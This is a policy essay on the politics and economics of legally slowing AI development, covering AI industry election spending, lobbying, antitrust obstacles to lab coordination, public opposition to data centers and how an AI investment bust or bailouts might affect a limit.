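- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it went on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

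Anthropic takes in $79 million in about ten hours, so the industry could have spent far more if it had expected the spending to be effective.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who did not oppose the law. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

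After that the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and observers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers. The table lists their main spending in close November races, including what they spent on the same candidates in primaries.

| Race | Network | Amount | Bet | Result |
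|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group | $4.8 million | For the Republican | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $0.6 million | For the Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $0.5 million | For the Republican | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | $0.3 million | For the Democrat | Won |
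| Florida, 25th District | Public First | $0.9 million | For the Republican | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $1.0 million | For the Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $0.3 million | For the Republican | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $0.6 million | Against the Republican | Won |

Five of the six bets on Republicans lost, and both bets that helped a Democrat won. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so a candidate's party explains these results better than AI money does. The South Carolina figure is also uncertain, because *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. The winner there called her opponent "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have hurt the candidate it backed.

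White reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This is weak evidence about AI money, because about $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing sides was crypto money in one Ohio race. Her other article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), is more useful for judging the AI networks' claims because it explains how a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of these groups' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which should fade after a year like this. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

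Election spending is only the most visible use of money in politics. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted about $29 million of spending by pro-AI groups, excluding nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. Companies also lobby officials directly, and the industry has had its own people in government, such as David Sacks, a venture capitalist who ran White House AI policy until March 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that weakened state AI rules, according to Fortune (2026). The order gave opponents of state regulation part of what they wanted without a vote in Congress.

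Congress had also failed for years to pass even narrow rules before Leading the Future began in August 2025. The AI super PACs can't have caused those failures, though ordinary lobbying might have.

### Jobs and local taxes

*Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, counted nearly 2,800 data centers announced or under construction. The group expected them to create about 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones, or about 250 permanent and 1,700 temporary jobs per site. Even by this estimate, the permanent jobs would amount to roughly 0.4% of US employment. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, found that the local benefits of a typical large data center fall substantially once construction ends.

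Electricians and builders benefit more from the construction of new data centers than from the operation of existing ones. A ban on new sites would therefore hurt them, but a limit on training would do so only if it reduced construction.

Local governments that already host data centers have an interest in those centers continuing to buy new chips. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters, gets a large part of its tax revenue from data centers. Some of that revenue comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value as it ages. If nobody could buy new chips, a county like Loudoun would lose revenue within a few years even if every data center stayed open.

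People in places without data centers don't seem to find the promise of tax revenue very persuasive. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### Officials' fear of a recession

Sacks has made the economic case against a slowdown more bluntly than anyone else close to the White House. While he was its "AI czar", he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", as Asianet Newsable reported. On May 3, 2026, after leaving that job, he wrote on X that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." He put AI's share of first-quarter economic growth at 75%.

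Bove shows how to calculate that share. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the economy's 2% growth. But this is the uncorrected method that Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) criticized. Subtracting the roughly 0.4 points that similar spending added in an ordinary year leaves about 1.1. If a third of that was spent on imports, about 0.75 points remain. Without them, the economy would still have grown by about 1.25%, which would be a poor quarter but not a halt in growth. Sacks also treats progress in AI and investment in AI as the same thing, but companies could keep building data centers to run existing models while a limit held back new ones.

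Other estimates suggest a serious but manageable loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI contributes over a percentage point of growth, counting both investment and extra spending by people whose shares have risen. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* reports the consultancy's view that a drop in AI investment probably wouldn't cause an American recession if demand for AI services held up. Taiwan and South Korea would be more likely to suffer.

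Officials' fears may matter more than economists' estimates, and the evidence about those fears is mixed. In July, a leaked Treasury document warned of "significant risk" to the whole economic system from AI companies, according to Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026), which relied on the news site NOTUS. But in October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed talk of "systemic" risk, according to Ruberry's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (2026). Treasury secretaries have good reason to sound calm, so he may be more worried than he admits. Even so, his comments have made it harder for the administration to argue that a slowdown would wreck the economy.

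### China and the White House

President Trump cited competition with China when he rejected a slowdown on September 13. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces". He spoke on a Sunday, so AI shares had not yet fallen in response to Amodei's essay.

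The next day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the alarm. He also complained about states that refuse permits for data centers, which he said make people and states wealthy. "It's the oil of the next 20, 25 years," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

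The administration's actions are better evidence of its motives than Trump's statements, because a politician who worried mainly about share prices might still prefer to talk about China. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, citing national security. Ghaffary and Curran report that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to comply. An administration that cared only about the industry's income would be unlikely to issue such an order. But Amodei complained in January that policymakers had largely rejected export controls on chips, which would hold back China and reduce Nvidia's sales. Rivalry with China seems to be a real motive, but it doesn't always outweigh Nvidia's sales.

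The administration has also supported only part of Amodei's September plan. It has encouraged labs to admit outside evaluators, which costs them little and does not reduce chip orders, but it has not taken up the idea of limiting the pace of AI development.

Huang's position is more careful than the President's. He praised a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, and he said that any lab whose leaders think they have lost control of it should slow down or stop. But he dismissed predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). The following day, as Slashdot relays, he argued against any general slowing and said new regulations weren't necessary because labs could hold back products until they knew the products were safe. Huang may well believe this, but it is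 also the position that costs Nvidia least. If one lab held back on its own, its rivals would presumably keep buying chips, while a rule for every lab could cut Nvidia's orders.

Even members of Congress who want some rules often raise competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called for "some guardrails" but said losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted decisive action "so that we can slow down". Neither said what Congress should do.

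Compensating the companies that lose income would not address the argument about rivalry with China. An agreement that China also kept, and that each side could check, would address it, but Nvidia would still lose orders.

### The labs and antitrust law

Superville and Tang report that Sacks, who still co-chairs a White House advisory council, replied to the lab chiefs in September that they could slow down without the government by agreeing among themselves not to build superintelligence. Such an agreement might be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers end up paying more for less.

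Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was itself an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

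The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Executives can reach the same opinion separately, and US courts generally protect companies that join together to ask the government for a law. Altman's promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments is more awkward for the companies because it looks a bit like accepting an offer. Even a weak case could make the labs' lawyers nervous about the meetings that a slowdown would require.

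There are decent reasons to be wary of an antitrust waiver. Labs would save money in a shared slowdown, which makes their chiefs plausible allies of one but also gives them a motive to use safety as cover for a cartel. The investor Michael Burry called their campaign "self-serving" for a different reason, arguing that warnings of danger work as hype before share sales. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

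A legal limit largely avoids this problem, because a lab that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors. So it is safer for the lab chiefs to ask Congress for a limit than to try to arrange one themselves. Support also extends beyond the three who spoke up first. The cofounder of Google DeepMind wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed more outside testing in a memo to staff. Suppliers are the companies most likely to lose from a shared limit, and they can no longer claim to speak for the whole industry on this question.

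### Voters and data centers

AI is unpopular in the United States. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September in which more than 75% of people had fears or concerns about its growth. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 14% of respondents favored data centers in their communities and 57% opposed them. That month, voters in Monterey Park, California, overwhelmingly approved a ban on building new ones, the first local vote of its kind. In an NBC survey, AI was less popular than the federal immigration enforcement agency.

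Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data center construction in December 2025, and by September 2026 candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from data centers. The parties in Congress still differ, however. Newsweek scored each member's record on data centers from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats to win. But voters had other complaints, including high inflation, and nobody can say how many seats would have had a different winner without the data centers.

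People object to data centers mostly because of electricity prices, water and land, so their opposition doesn't amount to a public demand for slower AI research. A developer that loses a vote in one town can try another, and one that pays for its own power supply may win the next vote. If enough places refuse, building becomes slower and more expensive everywhere. That would somewhat slow the growth of computing power, but it would not stop a lab from using its existing chips to train a dangerous model.

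Fear of losing jobs is more directly relevant to a slowdown. Tufts University's American AI Jobs Risk Index estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are vulnerable if employers adopt AI at a moderate pace, and nearly 20 million if they adopt it faster. Slower improvement in models would presumably spare some of those jobs. But the estimate depends heavily on how quickly employers adopt the tools already on sale, and a limit on training would not directly slow that adoption.

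The public mood weakens Olson's argument, as applied to AI, that the people who gain from a restriction will be too scattered to organize. Opponents of data centers are numerous, angry and concentrated in particular places, and they repeatedly beat the industry in November. Supporters of a slowdown could form an alliance with them, but each side would have to want something that the other cares about less.

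### Passing a limit and keeping it

If a frightening incident led Congress to pass a limit, most voters would be thinking about something else a year later, while chipmakers would still be paying lobbyists. So money probably has more influence over whether a limit survives than whether it passes.

American institutions partly offset this. A bill needs both houses of Congress and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Even with Democrats in control of Congress from January 2027, Trump could block a slowdown law for the rest of his term. But opponents would face the same obstacles if they later tried to repeal one. It would be easier for them to weaken its enforcement or persuade a new president to interpret it loosely. Restrictions based on an executive order or a voluntary accord have much less protection. The June order against Anthropic didn't hold up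 the company for long, since it released a strong new model in November.

The longer a limit lasted, the more income companies would forgo each year. Suppose AI companies earn $200 billion a year, and a limit freezes that income when it would otherwise grow by 30% a year. They would miss out on $60 billion in the first year and $543 billion in the fifth, so by the fifth year they should be willing to spend more to get the limit lifted.

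But some of the people who lost money would move on. Investors would sell their chip shares and buy something else, engineers would take other jobs, and factories would make other products where they could. These people would then stop caring about the growth they had missed. In the last two columns of this invented example, a fixed share of the interested parties leaves every year, and their grievance is no longer counted.

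| Year of the limit | Income forgone that year | Share of it that matters to those who remain, if 20% leave each year | The same, if 50% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $48 billion | $30 billion |
| 2 | $138 billion | $88 billion | $35 billion |
| 3 | $239 billion | $123 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $371 billion | $152 billion | $23 billion |
| 5 | $543 billion | $178 billion | $17 billion |

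With these numbers, pressure eventually falls only if more than about 23% leave each year. Whether investors would leave depends heavily on how long they expect the limit to last. Those who thought Congress would soon give in would keep their shares and help pay for the campaign against the limit, while those who thought it was permanent would sell. A limit that looks temporary could therefore attract more opposition than a stricter one that looks permanent.

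A slowdown would also give some groups a reason to keep it in place, such as software companies that fear competition from AI, owners of older chips, and evaluators with contracts to protect. These groups would be fewer and probably poorer than those the slowdown hurts, at least at first.

Pressures unrelated to money would also grow over time. If Chinese developers kept going, the American lead that Trump wants to protect would shrink every month. If the limit worked and nothing terrible happened, many people would conclude that there had never been any danger.

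### Ways to lower the cost

Legislators could weaken the opposition by writing a limit that costs companies less, but each obvious way to do this has both a political and a practical weakness.

Limiting training but leaving inference alone would let labs and cloud companies keep most of their current income. But the rule would not cover the research that labs do with finished models. Companies could also keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch them to training the day the limit ended. This design also offers almost nothing to the voters who dislike AI most, because the data centers would still go up and today's models would still threaten people's jobs.

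Giving two years' notice of a slowdown would spare labs the worst of their financial trouble, but they could spend the time training as fast as possible while cloud companies rushed to order chips. Legislators could discourage the rush by exempting only contracts signed before they announced the plan. But they would have to draft it in secret, and the announcement would then cause the kind of surprise that notice is supposed to prevent. Two years would also leave plenty of time to lobby for changes to the plan.

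The government could not plausibly fully compensate shareholders for a loss as large as Peter McCluskey's model predicts for a harsh pause, but it could cover something narrower, such as the profit that suppliers lose on cancelled orders. If the four biggest cloud companies halved their capital spending, suppliers would lose about $365 billion of sales a year. At the 44% operating margin that analysts expect of chipmakers, the lost profit would be about $160 billion, or 0.5% of US GDP. This is an upper estimate because builders earn much lower margins than chipmakers.

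Much of the money spent compensating companies for a slowdown would go to Nvidia and to companies in Taiwan and South Korea, which would be unlikely to please American voters. Sacks opposes bailouts for AI companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent has said the government will not act as a "liability shield" for the labs. Companies that expected compensation would also have a reason to sign more contracts beforehand. It would be cheaper, and probably more popular, to pay the construction workers and the counties that lost tax revenue. The chipmakers would then lose some sympathetic allies but would oppose a slowdown as much as before.

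The government could also give the public a share of the industry. Trump has said he will discuss a public stake in AI companies with their executives, OpenAI supports giving some of its equity to a public fund, and Sanders wants the largest companies to hand over half their stock. People might resent AI less if they owned part of it, but they would also lose money in a slowdown. If the government owned half of Anthropic at its first-day value of $1.75 trillion, a 30% fall in the shares would cost taxpayers about $260 billion.

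If investors believed that a limit would end after two years and that unrestricted growth would follow, they would have much less reason to mark down shares. A limit with an end date would probably be the easiest kind to pass, but it would also be the easiest to get rid of, because opponents would only have to block its renewal rather than repeal it, and they would have two years to prepare for the vote.

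## How an investment bust would change the prospects of a slowdown

Political fights over AI have so far taken place during a boom. An investment bust, a sharp fall in AI investment and valuations, would change what companies could lose from a limit and what governments would be willing to do. It could come about in three ways:

- Customers, lenders or shareholders lose confidence before any government restricts AI.
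- A restriction causes the bust.
- A bust comes for financial reasons while a restriction is in force, and politicians blame the restriction.

A bust would also slow AI directly by cutting the money for chips. This could make a legally required slowdown less likely, because fewer people would see a need for one.

### How an investment race ends

The BIS working paper *The AI investment race* found that competition makes companies overinvest, and it describes how such a race could end in a bust. If revenue disappoints, the companies with the most debt have to sell assets. AI chips have few other uses, so the most likely buyers are companies with the same problem, and prices fall steeply.

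Suppose a company owns $10 billion of chips and owes $6 billion, and its lender won't let the loan exceed 70% of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 30%, the chips are worth $7 billion and the loan is 86% of that. To get back to 70%, the company has to sell about $3.7 billion of chips, more than half of what it has, and repay debt with the proceeds. A company that owed $4 billion wouldn't have to sell any. But the forced sales push prices down further, which may put that company over the limit too.

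In the paper's model, losses from such sales grow with debt, and busts are deeper after bigger booms. One company's failure can spread to others through shareholdings and contracts, especially if a few companies dominate the network. Only a strong rise in productivity from AI can sustain the boom.

The BIS annual report uses the same kind of model for a scenario in which AI raises productivity half as much as hoped and some of the financing unwinds. The result is worse if companies have committed more by then, and the industry as a whole could lose money. The report compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real breakthrough and ended with a fall in investment and a recession.

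### Whether a bust is near

The best evidence against an imminent bust is that customers keep buying AI services. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and the big cloud companies are still short of capacity. Most AI debt is long-term, and the largest borrowers have other profitable businesses. The Economist argued in 2025 that the financial system could probably absorb an "AI chill", because big technology companies were paying for most data centers out of profits and well-funded investors were backing the start-ups.

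That argument is weaker now that companies borrow so much more. The four largest cloud spenders' free cash flow fell by 70% in a year, OpenAI's sales have stalled, and in early December chip shares were more than a quarter below their October peak. The BIS had reported in June that lenders were charging some AI companies more for risk, and that investors were pulling money out of some private lending funds. It also warned that shortages can encourage overbuilding. Companies that fear running out of chips or electricity sign long contracts for both, and they have to honor them even if demand falls.

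A bust could also start outside the industry. War in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 and pushed up oil prices. If central banks raised interest rates to control the resulting inflation, AI companies would find it harder to borrow even while their sales were growing.

On this evidence, failures among heavily indebted companies look more likely in the next year or so than a collapse in spending across the industry. But Zhang Tao, a BIS official, warns that a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes through lightly supervised funds (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

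### What happened after earlier busts

Relative to the economy, the British railway mania of the 1840s was larger than the AI boom. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts peak railway investment at 7% of GDP, about three times the share of US GDP that the four cloud companies are spending this year. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen 64% by the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012).

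Railway investment fell much later than share prices. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, shows that it peaked at about £44 million in 1847, two years after shares did. Parliament authorized just 8 miles of new railway in 1850, compared with 4,538 in 1846, but companies spent more in 1850 than in any year before 1845. They had put so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them. New investment had almost stopped by the early 1850s.

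Britain's railways kept growing throughout, from 2,536 miles in service in 1845 to 6,621 in 1850. Revenue per mile fell by 40%, but total revenue rose by more than half, from about £8.8 million to £13.8 million. Investors lost money because the new lines cost more and earned less than promised. Another railway boom followed in the 1860s, with about as much real investment as the first (Odlyzko).

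After 2000, American telecom companies cut their capital spending from about $120 billion to under $60 billion in three years. Ramzanali notes that up to 10,000 internet companies had started during the boom and that 4,800 had disappeared by mid-2003. The Nasdaq share index fell 80% and took 15 years to regain its peak. Internet use kept growing each year, partly over cables that bankrupt companies had laid.

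AI research had its own busts, often called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's research council, and the government then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities. At about the same time, the US military's research agency cancelled a speech-recognition grant of $3 million a year. British funding recovered a decade later with a £350 million computing program. In 1987 the roughly $500 million market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and the American agency cut its AI spending again.

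| Bust | Fall in investment | Length | The technology afterward | Regulation afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | From £44 million in 1847 to almost no new investment | About five years | Track in service kept growing | Stricter rules for companies, no limit on railways |
| US telecoms | About half | Three years | Internet use kept growing | Stricter accounting rules, looser rules for new fiber lines |
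| AI research, 1970s | Most British funding and some American grants | About a decade in Britain | Research slowed, but computers kept improving | None specific to AI |
| AI research, late 1980s | Collapse of a market worth half a billion dollars, and government cuts | Several years | Research moved to other methods | None specific to AI |

In earlier busts, progress slowed most in AI research, which depended on a few government funders. Researchers still benefited from better computers because banks, offices and other buyers kept paying for them. AI companies are now the main buyers of the most advanced chips, so a bust today would probably slow chip development as well.

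None of these busts led to a legal limit on how fast the technology could develop, but few people had been asking for one. Nuclear power is the main counterexample, since weak demand and stricter safety rules both held it back in the 1970s. A bust may therefore do more for a cause that already has public support.

### Effect on computing power

A cut in spending would take time to slow the growth of computing power. In an online exchange about whether AI shares might crash, Todd pointed out that past investment has already paid for some of the coming growth, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay at two to five years for the largest data centers. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began.

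Computing capacity could also keep growing while spending fell. If servers last six years and have made up a constant share of spending, hyperscalers bought about 41% of their current servers in 2026. On those assumptions, they could halve their purchases and still add servers faster than they retired them.

| Hyperscalers' spending in 2027–2029 | Servers at the end of 2029 (end of 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|
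| Nothing | 76 |
| Half the 2026 amount each year | About 140 |
| The same as in 2026 each year | About 200 |
| The forecast $1.1 trillion each year | About 250 |

These figures measure servers by purchase price, so better chips would raise the lower three. If spending fell by half, as it did in telecoms, the stock of servers would grow only about a third as fast as forecast.

If lenders alone lost confidence, hyperscalers could probably avoid a fall that deep. The four largest spenders' combined free cash flow was still positive over the year to September, so if their sales held up, they could keep spending at about that year's rate without borrowing. They would, however, have to give up much of the spending growth planned for 2027. Todd also thought shares could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers' revenue depends little on the business cycle, but he added that this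 had seemed more plausible when companies borrowed less.

Neoclouds, weaker builders and start-ups have much less money to draw on. The leading labs are in between. OpenAI has enough cash for nearly three years at its current rate of spending, and Anthropic has more cash and smaller losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projected that the computing power to train each next-generation model would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Either lab could pay for several such training runs during a bust.

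Governments would probably pay for some of the rest. Ramzanali notes that President Trump has already ordered federal agencies to encourage data centers with loans, guarantees and tax incentives. J.P. Morgan analysts added up what private investors could provide over five years and estimated that a further $1.4 trillion would have to come from other sources, including governments. China would presumably keep supporting its own developers through an American bust, and might see it as a chance to catch up.

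### Effect on AI timelines

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much less AI would improve if computing power grew more slowly. They measure ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's computing power for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

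They argue that time horizon depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. They conclude that if computing power for both training and experiments grows half as fast, time horizon also grows half as fast.

| Growth of computing power, compared with the past | Time for task length to double | Increase in task length over three years |
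|---|---|---|
| The same | 7 months | 35 times |
| Half as fast | 14 months | 6 times |
| A quarter as fast | 28 months | 2.4 times |

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. A serious bust could slow the growth of computing power sooner than in OpenAI's plans and so cause longer delays.

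The evidence for the rule is decent but limited. In two families of models that used the same algorithms at different sizes, ability rose with training compute about as the rule predicts, though the largest models improved slightly less than expected. The rule also assumes that computing power limits research more than labor does, which excludes the possibility of AI researchers improving AI software very quickly without more chips. Anthropic's business plan relies on AI speeding up its own research. If that works, a bust would delay AI by less than the table suggests.

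A bust would still cause a more lasting delay than a pause in research during which labs keep adding chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a lab comes out of such a pause with more computing power than it had when it stopped, so it reaches later milestones faster. The table below applies the same arithmetic to a one-year pause and to a bust that stops computing power from growing for a year. It assumes that computing power otherwise doubles every year and that progress depends on the total amount used for research.

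| When a milestone was due | Delay from the pause | Delay from the bust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year after the start | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 years after | 4 months | 9 months |
| 4 years after | 1 month | 11 months |

After four years of growth, the lab that paused has enough chips to make up the research it missed in about a month. The lab that went through the bust still has only half the computing power it would otherwise have had at any given date. A limit that does not restrict chip purchases therefore delays research mainly at the beginning. The delay from a bust grows, but it starts when lenders panic, which may not be when extra time for safety work would help most.

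### If the bust comes before any restriction

A bust would leave less wealth for a later limit to destroy. If the 41 AI-related companies in Bianco's count fell by 30% today, American households would lose about $5.8 trillion. After a bust that halved the companies' value, another 30% fall would cost households about $2.9 trillion. But debts wouldn't shrink with share prices, so a small further loss might ruin companies that had barely survived the bust. Those companies would fight a limit hard even though it put fewer dollars at risk.

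Legislators could avoid much of that fight by setting a limit that had no immediate effect. If data-center spending had fallen to $365 billion a year, a cap of $730 billion would restrict companies only if the industry recovered, and by then the regulator would have staff and some experience. Companies that expected a quick recovery would still object, and it would be hard to interest voters in a limit on spending that wasn't happening.

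AI companies could still lobby after a bust, and could afford another election campaign the size of 2026's even after losing most of their income. The survivors might also find it easier to organize if the industry consolidated as British railways did. After the railway mania, 15 companies held 61% of British railway capital, and by 1870 the same number held 80% (richardjohnbr (2008), in *Railways construction*). But a concentrated AI industry would be easier to inspect, because regulators would have fewer labs and data centers to watch.

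Public anger could help pass new laws, but people who have lost money usually want someone to blame. British investors blamed George Hudson, the "Railway King", who had cheated his shareholders. Odlyzko argues that building too many railways caused most of the damage, and that blaming Hudson let the public avoid thinking about its own mistakes. After the dot-com bust, courts convicted 30 Enron executives and Congress tightened accounting rules. Angry investors might demand honest accounting from AI companies without caring how fast the models improve.

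They might also care less about the danger. If AI shares collapsed because the models had disappointed customers, many voters would conclude that the warnings had been hype. It would be a mistake to conclude the same after a bust caused by high interest rates or a price war, because the models would be as capable as before. Supporters of a slowdown would have to explain that a product can be dangerous even if the company selling it loses money.

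A recession would make politicians still more reluctant to act. Ramzanali cites an estimate that an AI bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion. If households cut their annual spending by two cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $400 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP. If the four big cloud companies also halved their capex, GDP would fall by about another 0.8%, assuming that a third of that capex goes on imports. The total loss would be about 2% of GDP before knock-on effects. A limit on training would add little to this loss, but few politicians would want to defend any new restriction on business then.

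Governments might respond to an investment bust by loosening existing rules. In 2003, when telecom investment was at its lowest, American regulators freed companies from having to share most new home fiber lines with competitors, partly to get them building again. A struggling AI industry would ask for similar help, perhaps including relief from safety rules, and could point out that Chinese labs were still spending.

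Cheap chips would make recovery from a bust easier. Lenders who had seized a bankrupt neocloud's chips would sell them to the remaining firms, so most of the computing power would still be available. Data-center buildings and power supplies last for decades, and many chips would run for years. Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore seems to go too far in predicting that the AI bubble will leave only "waste and destruction", unlike the dot-com boom, which left useful networks. Still, The Economist noted that more than half of AI capex had gone on servers and chips that date quickly. After a long bust, labs would need new chips to get back to the frontier, so a limit on buying them would have more effect than in the first year or two.

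An investment bust would probably lower the economic cost of limiting AI but also reduce support for a limit. The railway and telecom busts suggest that the loss of support would matter more, unless an alarming incident reminded people of the danger or legislators already had a bill prepared.

### Rescues as leverage

A company that needs public money has to accept conditions. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it made the chief executive leave and took a majority stake. It could similarly require a failing lab to give safety evaluators access, report its large training runs or keep its models below a certain level of capability. It could ask a data-center owner to keep records of who rents its chips. Such conditions could take effect within weeks, without the vote in Congress that a general law would need.

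The companies most important to include in a slowdown are also the ones that could refuse a rescue and the conditions attached to it. Alphabet and Microsoft would have little need for one, and Anthropic could probably manage without one for a few years. Conditions on everyone else would restrain only the leaders' weaker competitors. Companies that accept a rescue may also be able to escape its conditions early by repaying the money. In June 2009, ten large banks repaid about $68 billion of rescue money, partly to escape limits on executive pay.

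A rescue may also give the government a reason to want faster growth. If it owned shares in a lab or had guaranteed a data center's debt, taxpayers would lose money when a limit on AI development reduced the value of the lab or data center. The government could reduce this conflict by taking a veto over dangerous training runs instead of shares, but the lack of a financial return would be harder to explain to voters.

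Governments may also be short of money for rescues. The BIS calculates that rich countries' deficits, excluding interest and the effects of the business cycle, have averaged 1.9% of GDP since 2022, nearly double the average of the previous two decades. With less room to borrow, governments might save banks and pension funds and let AI companies fail.

### Ramzanali's proposals for Congress

Ramzanali argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies, but should demand something in return, such as shares, if it does help. His main concern is that legislators will improvise. After the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a long financial reform law, in a hurry. The largest American banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. He therefore wants Congress to debate bolder reforms before an AI crash:

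- **Financing.** Ban suppliers from buying shares in their customers if such deals help cause the crash, make companies disclose who lends to data centers, and end state and local subsidies for building them.
- **Fraud.** Prosecute executives who break existing criminal law. He says there is no evidence of criminal fraud so far.
- **Public computing.** Let national laboratories and state computing centers buy stranded data centers cheaply for a "public cloud", and keep funding AI research that serves the public.
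- **Workers.** Expand unemployment insurance, create public jobs and restrict workplace surveillance.
- **Separation.** Forbid companies that develop AI models from owning data centers or designing chips.
- **Regulation.** Treat chips, cloud computing and AI models somewhat like public utilities, set up a new agency to regulate digital markets, and ban business models based on surveillance.

He models the separation rule on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which forced banks to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. Alphabet would have to sell its cloud and chip businesses, Amazon and Microsoft would have to split off theirs, and Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in labs.

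None of these proposals limits how capable AI models may become, because Ramzanali is concerned with financial stability and corporate power. Some would still affect a slowdown. Separation would stop Alphabet from funding both a lab and its data centers from the same profits, and labs would have to raise money from outside investors. A new regulator could later take on safety rules. But a public cloud would keep more chips running than the market would, and public research money could replace some of the spending that companies cut.

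Congress would probably adopt only part of the list. Banning state subsidies fits the public mood about data centers, but breaking up the largest American companies during a crash could frighten investors further. His advice to prepare early is useful even to people who disagree with his reforms. Supporters of a slowdown could draft rescue conditions and a spending cap now, so that both are ready if companies ask for help.

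### If a restriction causes the bust

A sudden, strict limit could cause a bust by ending the growth that investors had paid for. AI would slow by more than the law required. A limit on training, for example, wouldn't stop a company from building data centers to serve customers, but frightened lenders might refuse to finance them. Some supporters of a slowdown would welcome the extra delay, but it would come with bankruptcies and job losses that voters could trace directly to the law.

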